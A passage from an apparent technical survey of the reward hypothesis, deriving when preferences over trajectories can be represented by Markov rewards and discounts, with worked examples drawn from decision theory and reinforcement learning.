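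Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects to Shah on different grounds, arguing that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on any preferences that would fit its behaviour. Suppose a robot uses a little battery charge to switch from the stairs to the lift, from the lift to idling, and from idling back to the stairs. An observer could invent a utility that ranks repeating this cycle highest. But if the robot prefers having more charge to having less, it has a reason to stop, and stopping changes what it does. This argument seems right, but it requires evidence about the robot's preferences besides the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

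Questions about lotteries can provide such evidence. Suppose we see an agent do "a then a". That fits the owner's utilities in the example, but it also fits a utility of 1 for "a then a" and 0 for everything else. The owner considers "b then a" just as good as "a then a", whereas an agent with the other utility would rather have a one-in-a-hundred chance of "a then a" than "b then a" for certain.

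The owner's answers can also fail to fit any utility. She was indifferent between b and a 1/3 chance of "b then a". By independence, she must then be indifferent between an even chance of b and a 1/6 chance of "b then a", with nothing otherwise in both cases. If she strictly prefers one of these, no utility matches her preferences. So the vNM theorem's axioms rule out some preferences over lotteries, which Bowling and colleagues start from, but they rule out almost no single observed course of behaviour.

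Still, that content concerns only how the owner weighs risks, since the axioms let her rank the seven certain trajectories in any order. Limits on the form of the reward do restrict the order. If a and b each had a fixed reward and the return were a plain sum, "a then b" and "b then a" would always have the same return, which the owner's utilities of 2.5 and 3 rule out. The hypothesis is therefore nearly trivial about what one can want if the reward can use unlimited memory, but not if the reward must be Markov.

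### People who violate the axioms

People have doubted independence since the theory was new. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that is now a standard counterexample to it. The first choice is between one million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second.

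No utility for the prizes allows both preferences. In each choice, the two options share an 89% part, which is a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The remaining 11% comes down to the same comparison in both choices, between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of five million. Under independence, the shared part can't affect which of these is preferred.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same kind of pattern in *Prospect Theory* (1979), using hypothetical sums of money. Of 95 respondents, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. With u(0) = 0, the first preference means u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second means 0.2 × u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four makes 0.8 × u(4,000) greater than u(3,000), which contradicts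 the first inequality.

In a 1981 study, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When a second group was told that 400 people would die under the safe programme, only 22% chose it. The lotteries are the same in both versions. A person whose answers change in this way doesn't have a single preference relation over lotteries for the axioms to apply to.

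Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. Their theorem concerns goals that people can express rationally, so evidence that people behave irrationally doesn't contradict it.

This is a good reply when people make mistakes. A chess player who blunders still wants to win. One study that Bowling and colleagues cite, Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, is about people who judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Someone who makes this error about probabilities may still have orderly preferences.

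The reply works less well for Allais's choices. People facing them know all the probabilities and are asked only which lottery they prefer. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as this kind of preference, so the choice can't be a mistake in pursuing some separate goal. Some people do treat their answers as mistakes. The statistician Leonard Savage first chose as most people do, then changed his mind after thinking it over. But Allais defended the usual pattern as reasonable.

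The vNM theorem only establishes which preferences a utility can represent. It doesn't show that such people's preferences will leave them worse off, so calling them irrational for that reason needs a separate argument. *There are no coherence theorems*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes this point about the whole family of results to which the theorem belongs. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none, and according to the post, no theorem shows that agents who violate the axioms must pursue dominated strategies.

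A different defence is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than simply winning nothing, because of the regret. A trajectory includes what the agent has observed, so it can include the offer of the million. The two ways of winning nothing are then different trajectories with different utilities, and Allais's pattern violates no axiom. This is plausible for regret, but if any difference between two situations may count, almost no pair of real choices can violate independence, and the triviality objection applies again.

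Even if the violations are irrational, they matter to a designer who wants to measure somebody's utility. Suppose the respondent made both of the majority choices in the 1979 study, and utility is scaled so that 0 has utility 0 and 4,000 has utility 1. If the designer compares 3,000 for certain with gambles on 4,000, the break-even method gives 3,000 a utility above 0.8. If she compares a 25% chance of 3,000 with smaller chances of 4,000, it gives a utility below 0.8. The reward she ends up with therefore depends partly on which questions she asks.

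## When a reward can ignore the past

If preferences satisfy only the vNM axioms, the same transition can need a different reward after every past. A Markov reward requires a further condition, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose memorylessness. Under this condition, putting the same past before two lotteries never changes the owner's preference between them. For every transition t and all lotteries A and B,

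$$A \succeq B \iff t\cdot A \succeq t\cdot B$$

Here t · A is the lottery in which t happens first, followed by a trajectory drawn from A. Applying the condition repeatedly extends it to pasts with several transitions.

Suppose the parcel robot is on the landing and can take the parcel either to the office or to the bins. If the owner prefers the office, memorylessness requires her to prefer it whether the robot came up the stairs or through the basement. She can still dislike the basement route, since it makes both trajectories worse without changing which one she prefers. But if damp in the basement ruins the parcel and she wants ruined parcels in the bins, her preference depends on the route, which violates memorylessness.

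Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that in a Markov world the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. This is plausible when the owner cares about whether the parcel is damp, which is a physical fact about it. It is less convincing when the owner cares about something that has no physical effect. Suppose the owner wants two offices to take turns receiving the first delivery of the day. The state could be enough to predict everything that happens in the building without recording whose turn it is, but the owner's preference depends on whose turn it is.

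A person can also violate memorylessness without changing their mind. The owner can decide in the morning that a parcel that goes through the basement should end up in the bins, and still want that when a parcel does. Economists call this agreement between earlier and later preferences dynamic consistency. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states an axiom of this kind in which each comparison includes a summary of the past, so preferences can be consistent over time and still depend on what has happened.

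### A reward and a multiplier for each transition

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and memorylessness if and only if some utility has the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(h), \qquad m(t)>0$$

for every transition t and every trajectory h that can follow it, with the empty trajectory at 0. Each transition has a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t) that scales everything after it.

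To see why, fix a transition t and give every lottery A a second score, u(t · A). This score is also an average over trajectories, and memorylessness ensures that it ranks lotteries the same way as u, so it is another vNM utility for the same preferences. Two such utilities can differ only in scale and zero point, so u(t · A) must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of u(A).

We can work out both numbers. Let k be a trajectory that the owner prefers to the empty one, and suppose she finds h exactly as good as a gamble with a chance c of k and nothing otherwise. Then u(h) = c · u(k). By memorylessness, "t then h" is as good as a gamble with a chance c of "t then k" and t alone otherwise, so

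$$u(t\cdot h)=u(t)+c\,\big(u(t\cdot k)-u(t)\big)=u(t)+\frac{u(t\cdot k)-u(t)}{u(k)}\,u(h)$$

The reward r(t) is therefore u(t), and the multiplier is the fraction in front of u(h). The multiplier is positive because the owner prefers k to nothing and so also prefers "t then k" to t alone.

Conversely, the formula implies that u(t · A) − u(t · B) = m(t)(u(A) − u(B)). Since m(t) is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so t can't change the preference between A and B.

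If we multiply every utility by ten, the rewards also grow tenfold, but the multipliers stay the same because they are ratios of utilities. The rewards are therefore unique up to a positive scale factor. The multipliers are unique unless u(h) = 0 for every trajectory h that can follow t, in which case m(t) can be any positive number.

This saves a great deal of work. With two transitions, four numbers now determine the utility of every trajectory, however long.

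The agent can also ignore its past when choosing what to do next. After a past h, a continuation k makes the total utility u(h) + m(h)u(k), where m(h) is the product of the multipliers along h. The agent can no longer change u(h) or m(h), so it should choose the continuation with the highest expected u(k), whatever h was. If the environment is also Markov, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove this assuming that every policy's expected return exists as a limit.

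Pitis (2019) had already derived a similar formula for reinforcement learning in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, and noted that Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) had found similar utilities in economics. Pitis ranks state-policy pairs, whereas Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rank finite trajectories. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) derives the same formula from the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency is enough there because the preferences in a state concern only what the agent does from that state on, which already excludes the past.

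### Preferring something γ times as much

Bowling and colleagues reach almost the same formula from a different condition, temporal γ-indifference. Under this condition, putting a transition t first multiplies every difference in preference by the same factor γ(t). Stating this as an axiom takes care because a preference relation contains only rankings, not the sizes of those differences.

Lotteries provide a way around this. Suppose the owner prefers A to B by as much as she prefers C to D. In utilities, u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). If we move the negative terms across and halve both sides, we get

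$$\tfrac12u(A)+\tfrac12u(D)=\tfrac12u(B)+\tfrac12u(C)$$

Each side is now the utility of an even lottery. So the owner's two preferences are equally strong exactly when she is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. We can ask her whether she is indifferent without mentioning utilities.

If her preference for A over B is α times as strong as her preference for C over D, the same steps give unequal weights:

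$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}A+\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}D\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}B+\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}C$$

In the previous section's example with two transitions, the owner's utilities were 2 for a, 1 for b, 2.5 for "a then b" and 3 for "b then a". Her preference for a over b is twice as strong as her preference for "b then a" over "a then b". With α = 2, she should therefore be indifferent between two lotteries. One produces a with probability 1/3 and "a then b" otherwise, and the other produces b with probability 1/3 and "b then a" otherwise. Both have a utility of 7/3.

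Temporal γ-indifference applies this to the same pair of lotteries with and without t in front. The preference for t · A over t · B must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, which means that for all A and B,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

The factor γ(t) may differ between transitions, but it must lie between 0 and 1 and can't depend on A or B.

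Suppose the owner faces an even chance of A or B, and t will come before one of them. If γ(t) = 1, she has to be indifferent about which one t comes before, even if she likes A far more than B. If γ(t) is below 1, she would rather put t before the worse of the two, because t makes whatever follows it matter less.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem says that a preference relation satisfies the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r(t) for each transition and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

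$$u(\text{empty})=0, \qquad u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

is a utility whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the preference relation does.

The proof from the axioms to the reward has three steps.

1. The vNM theorem provides a utility u. We shift it so that the empty trajectory has utility 0, and let r(t) be u(t).
2. In temporal γ-indifference, we let A be any trajectory h and B the empty trajectory. The owner must then be indifferent between a lottery over "t then h" and nothing and a lottery over t and h, with weights 1/(1 + γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) in each.
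3. Indifferent lotteries have equal utilities. Writing both out and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t · h) + γ(t) · 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula.

For the other direction, suppose u has this form. Averaging over trajectories extends the formula to lotteries, so u(t · A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t), and so does u(t · B) − γ(t)u(B). Setting these equal and rearranging gives

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)$$

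If we move the negative terms to the other side of the equation and divide by 1 + γ(t), each side becomes the utility of one of the two lotteries in the axiom, so the owner is indifferent between them. The vNM axioms hold because the owner ranks lotteries by expected utility.

If we apply the formula to each transition in turn, a trajectory of three transitions has the utility

$$u(t_1\cdot t_2\cdot t_3)=r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$$

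This is the return with a transition-dependent discount, the formula that Bowling and colleagues use to interpret "cumulative sum". The preferences determine both the reward and the discount, so the designer cannot choose the discount separately.

The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. Its zero point is fixed because the empty trajectory has utility 0. The discount is any function for which temporal γ-indifference holds, and it is unique unless the owner is indifferent between all trajectories.

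### Recovering the four numbers

The formula also shows how to find the discount. For any trajectory h whose utility isn't 0,

$$\gamma(t)=\frac{u(t\cdot h)-u(t)}{u(h)}$$

In the example, "a then a" has a utility of 3 and "b then b" has a utility of 2. The rewards are the utilities of single transitions, so r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1. With h = b, γ(a) = (2.5 − 2)/1 = 0.5, and with h = a, γ(a) = (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. The same calculations for b give (2 − 1)/1 = 1 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1. So a halves the value of everything after it, while b leaves that value unchanged.

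We can check the axiom directly by taking a as A and b as B.

| Transition in front | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| a, with γ = 0.5 | ⅔ "a then a" + ⅓ b: 2 + ⅓ = 7/3 | ⅔ "a then b" + ⅓ a: 5/3 + ⅔ = 7/3 |
| b, with γ = 1 | ½ "b then a" + ½ b: 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | ½ "b then b" + ½ a: 1 + 1 = 2 |

The past-dependent rewards that the previous section gave this owner are just these two Markov rewards, halved after an a.

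The scale of the rewards doesn't matter, but adding a constant does. If we add 1 to both rewards, "a then a" has a utility of 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 and "b then a" has 2 + 3 = 5. The owner was indifferent between these two, so the new rewards no longer match her preferences.

The four numbers also determine the utilities of longer trajectories. For example, "a, b, a" has a utility of 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. The vNM axioms alone don't determine this utility, so we can use it to test whether the owner's preferences satisfy temporal γ-indifference. If she reports a different break-even point for "a, b, a", her preferences violate it, even though the shorter trajectories fit.

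Preferences that pass every such test can still be surprising. This owner prefers a to b. She also prefers "b, b, b, a", with a utility of 5, to "b, b, b, b", with a utility of 4. Yet she prefers the worse start followed by the worse finish, with a utility of 1 + 4 = 5, to the better start followed by the better finish, with a utility of 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. This is because starting with a halves the value of the finish. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that memorylessness doesn't settle such comparisons, but their stronger condition of additivity does.

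### A taste for variety

Now suppose a is watering a large plant and b is watering a small one. Watering the large plant twice is no better than watering it once, so the owner's utilities are 2 for a, 1 for b, 2 for "a then a" and 3 for "a then b".

If h is a, then γ(a) = (2 − 2)/2 = 0. If h is b, then γ(a) = (3 − 2)/1 = 1. Since γ(a) can't be both 0 and 1, no Markov reward represents the owner's preferences. These preferences also violate memorylessness, because she prefers a to b at the start but b to a once she has had an a. If the observation showed whether the soil was wet, watering a wet plant would be a separate transition that could have its own reward. A later section discusses this remedy.

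Preferences can violate memorylessness even if they never reverse the order of two trajectories offered with certainty. Suppose a and b are still worth 2 and 1, but "a then a" is worth 3 and "a then b" is worth 2.8. Someone with these preferences prefers a to b both at the start and after an a. But γ(a) would have to be 0.5 when h is a and 0.8 when h is b.

Suppose the owner can choose between b and a gamble with a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of nothing. At the start, she prefers the gamble, which is worth 1.2, to b. After an a, she prefers b, because the gamble brings the total to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, while "a then b" is worth 2.8. So a designer who asks only about guaranteed outcomes could wrongly conclude that the owner ignores the past.

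### Why "exactly one light" has no Markov reward

The two-room task from the work of Abel and colleagues, in which the robot should leave exactly one light on, fails for the same reason. Let A be leaving the second room's light off and B leaving it on. Under any Markov reward, putting a transition t first gives

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\big(u(A)-u(B)\big), \qquad \gamma(t)\ge 0$$

If the robot left the first light on, the owner strictly prefers A, so the left side is positive and u(A) must be greater than u(B). If it left the first light off, she strictly prefers B, so u(B) must be greater than u(A). Under a Markov reward, the past can weaken or remove a preference but can't reverse it, so no Markov reward can represent her preferences.

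Bowling and colleagues also trace this case to temporal γ-indifference, but their explanation mentions only the past in which the robot took the first action in the first room. That past alone doesn't produce a contradiction, because a reward of 1 for leaving the second light off would match the owner's preference. The contradiction also requires the other past, in which the owner wants the opposite.

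The requirement that γ isn't negative is essential here. Suppose leaving the first light off earned 1 and had a discount of −1, leaving it on earned 0 and had a discount of 1, and leaving the second light off earned 1. Then both trajectories with exactly one light on would have a return of 1, and the other two would have a return of 0. But a discount of −1 turns every later reward into a penalty, so the agent would have to remember whether it should currently collect rewards or avoid them.

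### Transitions after which nothing matters

Given the vNM axioms, temporal γ-indifference and memorylessness are equivalent if γ(t) can be any positive number, but they differ when γ(t) is exactly 0. Bowling and colleagues mistakenly include 0 when they state this equivalence. Memorylessness also allows γ(t) to exceed 1, which the Markov Reward Theorem excludes.

Suppose unloading in the office ends the robot's job, and the owner doesn't care what it does afterwards. Then γ(unload) is 0, and she is indifferent between "unload, then A" and "unload, then B" for all A and B. But she still has preferences between A and B themselves, such as preferring a robot that takes the stairs to one that stands idle. Memorylessness requires the same preference before and after unloading, so it rules out this ordinary goal. The proof of equivalence assumes that γ(t) is positive, so it doesn't cover this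 case.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use a version of memorylessness that allows for endings. Each event must either leave all preferences between futures unchanged or make the owner indifferent between all futures. They call the second type of event terminal. Under the vNM axioms, the multiplier is then positive for ordinary events and 0 for terminal ones, and the job can end when the robot unloads.

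Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's original version could also describe tasks that end, but it relied on the environment to end them, by giving each transition some probability of stopping the process. No trajectory continued past the end, so the owner had nothing to compare there. Bowling and colleagues define preferences without reference to the environment, so they need a discount of 0 to describe a task that ends.

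### From trajectories to policies

The reward hypothesis concerns what an agent should do. The theorem, which concerns lotteries over finite trajectories, applies because a policy produces such a lottery over its first n transitions. A trajectory's utility equals its return, so the lottery's utility is $V_n^\pi$, the policy's expected return over those n steps. At every n, the owner therefore prefers one policy's lottery to another's exactly when the first policy has the higher expected return.

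Bowling and colleagues apply their "from some step onwards" test to both the lotteries and the expected returns, so the two rankings of policies agree in every environment. Abel and Ho call the test a natural rule but only one of several possible, and note that the preference may keep switching for a long time before it settles.

They also restate the theorem as if all five axioms were necessary for a Markov reward to represent preferences over policies, which is slightly too strong. At step n, any two policies have both produced trajectories of n transitions, so comparing them never requires comparing a short trajectory with a long one. An owner with no view on such comparisons violates completeness, but a Markov reward could still match her ranking of policies. The axioms are necessary if the reward has to match her preferences over all lotteries.

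The same rule covers the usual kinds of task.

In an episodic task, such as a game, the final transition has a discount of 0. The running totals stop changing once the game ends, so comparing them means comparing total scores.

With a constant discount below 1, the running totals approach the usual discounted return, so the policy with the larger return has the larger running total from some step on. The rule can also separate policies whose discounted returns are equal. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards has a return of 1. A reward of 0.5 at every step also has a return of 1, but its running total after n steps is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is always less than 1. The rule therefore strictly prefers the first policy, whereas the usual criterion treats the two as equally good.

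For average reward, every discount is 1. Suppose one policy earns nothing for 1,000 steps and 2 at every step after that, while another earns 1 at every step. Their totals are equal at step 2,000, and the first policy stays ahead after that. Bowling and colleagues prove that whenever one policy has a higher long-run average than another, its total eventually stays higher too. This is because its average so far eventually stays above the other's, and multiplying both averages by the number of steps preserves their order.

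The rule can also distinguish between policies with the same long-run average reward. If two policies both earn 1 per step but one also receives a bonus of 5 at the start, its total is always 5 higher.

The rule doesn't rank two policies if each keeps overtaking the other, as happens with the first section's policy with the swinging total and a policy that earns no reward. Completeness still holds because the owner can compare the two lotteries at every step, even though her preference between them keeps changing. The theorem still applies because the reward and the preferences leave the same pairs of policies unranked.

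Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead compare policies by the limits of their returns, which leaves more pairs unranked. If a policy's total alternates between 1 and 0, it has no limit, so they can't compare the policy with one that earns nothing. Under Bowling and colleagues' rule, the alternating policy is better because its total is never lower and is repeatedly higher. Sobel (1975) and Pitis handle endless sequences in other ways, so the rule for such cases is an assumption beyond the axioms.

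### The agent's preferences or a designer's

The proof works for any countable set of transitions, as long as trajectories are finite sequences of them. If the goal is the agent's own, a transition is an observation and the action the agent takes in response. If the goal is a designer's, the transitions are whatever she observes. For example, if she sees the full state of the building, her reward depends on the state and the action.

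Bowling and colleagues have the designer multiply each reward by all earlier discounts and send the agent the product, so the agent only has to add up what it receives. The designer could instead send the reward and the discount as two separate numbers.

With this method, the reward the designer calculates depends only on the current transition, but the number she sends also depends on the past. In the example, she would send 1 for b at the start, 0.5 for b after one a, and 0.25 after two. She only has to keep track of the product of the discounts, not the whole trajectory, but an agent that sees only the current transition can't predict the reward it will receive for b. This problem doesn't arise if every discount is 1.

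### Building the reward from answers

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the reward and the discount from the owner's preferences. For each transition t, it needs only two trajectories, t and "t then t", along with the empty trajectory. It finds their utilities by sorting and break-even gambles, as in the previous section. After shifting the utilities so that the empty trajectory has 0, it sets

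$$r(t)=u(t), \qquad \gamma(t)=\frac{u(t\cdot t)}{u(t)}-1$$

The second formula is the earlier one for γ(t), with t itself as h.

With two transitions, the algorithm sorts five trajectories. The empty one is worst and "a then a" is best. The owner's break-even chances of "a then a" are 1/3 for b and 2/3 for both a and "b then b". This gives r(a) = 2/3, r(b) = 1/3, γ(a) = 1/(2/3) − 1 = 0.5 and γ(b) = (2/3)/(1/3) − 1 = 1. The rewards are a third of their earlier values because the best trajectory now has a utility of 1 instead of 3. The five trajectories don't include "a then b", but its utility follows as 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 5/6, which is 2.5 on the old scale.

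The formula for the discount divides by zero if r(t) is 0. This is a serious limitation because many tasks, such as chess, normally give no reward until the end. The general formula avoids the problem by using any other trajectory with a nonzero utility as h. In chess, a designer could find the discount for a move before the last by comparing that move followed by a win with the win alone.

Bowling and colleagues' printed pseudocode for the break-even search also adjusts the odds in the wrong direction. When the owner prefers a trajectory to the gamble, the search increases the chance of the worst outcome, which makes the gamble worse. Ordinary repeated halving does find the break-even odds.

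The number of steps is roughly proportional to n log n, where n is twice the number of transitions. With 1,000 observations and four actions, there are 4,000 transitions and about 8,000 trajectories to sort. That takes around 100,000 comparisons, not counting the break-even questions. A program that already has the preferences in some other form could make these comparisons in a moment, but a person couldn't answer that many questions. If the observations are camera images, there are too many transitions for even a program to list.

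The algorithm also assumes, without checking, that the preferences satisfy all five axioms. Given the taste for variety, it would find r(a) = 2 and γ(a) = 0 on the original scale. It would then predict a utility of 2 for "a then b", which the owner values at 3. An agent trained on this reward would water the large plant and have no incentive to water the small one afterwards. To detect the mistake, the designer would have to ask about trajectories that the algorithm doesn't use, such as "a then b".

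## What discounting assumes about preferences

The Markov Reward Theorem allows a different discount for each transition, but most reinforcement learning uses one constant discount or none. Researchers have made these choices mainly for practical reasons, such as easier proofs. Each choice also assumes something about preferences, because an owner's preferences can satisfy all five of the theorem's axioms and still not be representable with any constant discount.

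### One discount for everything

Economists asked what a constant discount assumes about preferences long before reinforcement learning adopted it. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) studied preferences between infinite consumption programmes, which specify what someone consumes in every period. He derived impatience from conditions on those preferences instead of assuming it.

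His best-known condition is stationarity. If αx is the programme that starts with consumption α and then continues with x one period late, stationarity means that

$$\alpha x \succeq \alpha y \iff x \succeq y$$

Discounting assumes that if two programmes start the same way, removing the shared start and moving the rest earlier doesn't change which is better. *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, an essay on the HET Website, gives the example of a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, and so must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

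This is close to memorylessness, which still allows a different discount for each transition. Koopmans gets a single constant discount because he also assumes that the future doesn't affect how someone ranks options for the present. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state this assumption as initial-tradeoff independence, which means that consumption from the third period on can't change a preference between options for the first two.

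The owner in the previous sections violates this condition. For her, a has a reward of 2 and halves the reward of everything after it, while b has a reward of 1 and changes nothing, so she prefers to start with a only if little follows. She prefers "a, b" to "b, b", by 2.5 to 2. If two more b's follow in both cases, she prefers "b, b, b, b" to "a, b, b, b", by 4 to 3.5.

Given stationarity, initial-tradeoff independence and some technical conditions, Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that the value of a programme is the sum of $\rho^{t-1}u(x_t)$ over all periods t, with one discount factor ρ strictly between 0 and 1. The discount factor has to be below 1 because the programmes never end. Without discounting, a planner could starve the first generation for a tiny improvement in every later period, since the endless improvements would add up to more than any single loss. Koopmans required that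 the first period make a difference to a programme's value.

Endless programmes also cause a technical problem. Bleichrodt and colleagues say that Koopmans never specified which programmes his preferences covered, and that his axioms unintentionally implied that utility is bounded. They fix this by allowing only programmes whose remote future hardly affects preferences.

### Preferences that no constant discount fits

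In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The designer values staying on the low path forever at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50. She also values four routes that end on the low path:

- from the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70;
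- from the high path, jumping down twice in a row is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60.

Suppose a constant discount γ fits these numbers. Waiting one step on the middle path and then taking a route worth 80 is worth 70 in total, so the reward for waiting must be 70 − 80γ. Similarly, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on it forever is worth 10 more than staying on the high path forever. The designer wanted it to be worth 50 less. Changing γ, rescaling the utilities or moving their zero point doesn't remove the conflict.

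The numbers fit if the discount is allowed to vary. Pitis gives one set of rewards and discounts that works, shown here beside the rewards that a constant discount of 0.9 would require.

| Step | Reward | Discount | Reward if every discount is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay low | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 | −10 |
| stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 | −2 |
| jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 | −2 |
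| stay high | 25 | 0.5 | −3 |

The reversal can occur in a choice that a single agent faces, as well as between agents that start in different places. An agent on the high path can either stay there or jump to the middle and stay there. These options are worth 50 and −2 with the varying discounts, but −30 and −20 with the constant discount, so an agent using the constant discount would jump when it should stay.

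Pitis says that nothing about the designer's utilities looks irrational at a glance, and backs this up with seven axioms that they satisfy. The axioms apply to "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with the policy the agent follows from there. Four of them are a version of the vNM axioms. The other three are about time:

- If two policies produce the same process from a given state, the designer is indifferent between them. This rules out the steady-state counterexample from the work of Abel and colleagues.
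- Preferences are dynamically consistent, so the designer ranks plans the same way before and after the agent takes the current action.
- If the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of the first policy as n grows.

A constant discount below 1 satisfies all seven axioms. The cliff example shows that preferences can satisfy all seven without having such a discount, so someone who defends a constant discount as a requirement of rationality needs a further axiom. Initial-tradeoff independence would be enough, but it is hard to see why a rational person has to accept it. The example also has a weakness, because Pitis assigns the utilities without explaining why anyone would hold them.

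### Discounts above 1

Pitis's axioms allow a discount above 1, so a transition can make everything after it matter more. For example, an owner may care more about every later step if the robot has picked up a donor organ instead of a parcel.

On the cliff, suppose an agent that tries to stay high trips half the time and slides to the middle path, from which it jumps straight to the low one. If staying high has a discount of 1.2, the utility U of this policy satisfies

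$$U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5\times 80)$$

so U is 182.5. An agent that never tripped would have unbounded utility, but that has probability zero. On average, each attempt to stay high multiplies the weight of further attempts by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the total stays finite.

Meyer and Epstein, who found similar formulas in economics, concluded that discounts can't exceed 1. They assumed that utility is bounded, and repeating a transition with a discount above 1 in front of a suitable trajectory would raise the utility without limit. Pitis replies that some repetitions are impossible. For example, White can't play the pawn move e4 again and again in a chess game, so nobody needs preferences about games in which that happens.

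This argument can't be made for finite trajectories, and Bowling and colleagues build the limit of 1 into their axiom. The limit is convenient for endless tasks, but an owner whose preferences violate it isn't obviously confused.

### A constant discount that gets the best policy right

A designer can always keep a constant discount if she cares only about the best policy. Let U* be the utility of acting optimally. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis defines the reward

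$$R(s,a)=U^*(s,a)-\gamma\,E[U^*(s')]$$

where s′ is the next state. Pitis calls the resulting problem the "optimizing MDP". Its optimal policy is the designer's, and its optimal values equal her utilities.

The last column of the cliff table contains these rewards for γ = 0.9. An agent that maximizes them follows the best policy, which is to get down to the low path immediately. The rewards misrank only worse policies, such as staying high forever. Pitis proves that the designer's loss from a suboptimal policy is a linear function of the agent's loss in the optimizing MDP, taken over all states. But a smaller loss for one doesn't guarantee a smaller loss for the other. Rewarding each prescribed action has the same weakness, and the designer again has to know the optimal utilities before she can write down the reward.

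It also follows that watching an agent behave optimally can never reveal that a constant discount misdescribes its preferences. Detecting this requires learning how the agent ranks its worse options.

### A plain sum of rewards

Dropping the discount altogether requires the condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. Take any pasts g and h, any lotteries A, B, C and D, and any probability p. Then

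$$p(g\cdot A)+(1-p)C \succeq p(g\cdot B)+(1-p)D \iff p(h\cdot A)+(1-p)C \succeq p(h\cdot B)+(1-p)D$$

Memorylessness also lets one swap the past that precedes two options. Additivity is stronger because it allows this swap even inside lotteries whose remaining parts, C and D, differ.

To see why this removes the discount, start with an even chance of a trajectory k or nothing. The owner is of course indifferent between this lottery and itself. Now put a transition t before k in one copy and before nothing in the other. Additivity keeps her indifferent, so

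$$\tfrac12\big(r(t)+m(t)u(k)\big)=\tfrac12 r(t)+\tfrac12 u(k)$$

and m(t) must be 1 whenever u(k) isn't 0. The converse is easy, because changing the past then adds the same amount to both sides of any comparison.

If a courier firm earns a fixed fee for each parcel, whenever it arrives, and wants to maximize its expected income, its preferences over deliveries are additive. It is indifferent between delivering one parcel for certain and an even chance of delivering two or none. The owner in our example would rather have one a for certain than an even chance of two or none, because a alone is worth 2 and "a then a" is worth only 3.

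A quiz in which taking a hint halves every later prize satisfies memorylessness but not additivity. Taking a hint never changes which of two later rounds is better, but it changes how much they count, so calculating the contestant's total requires a multiplier as well as a reward.

If preferences are additive and some parts of a trajectory are already fixed, the agent can improve each remaining part separately. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest checking whether a task has this property, since the additivity axiom itself is hard to interpret. They acknowledge that the check can only rule additivity out, because preferences can pass it without being additive.

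Many economists have used additive utility for its convenience. In a survey of alternatives to it, Becker and Boyd write that researchers set aside its economic plausibility to get mathematically simple models.

### A discount as a chance of stopping

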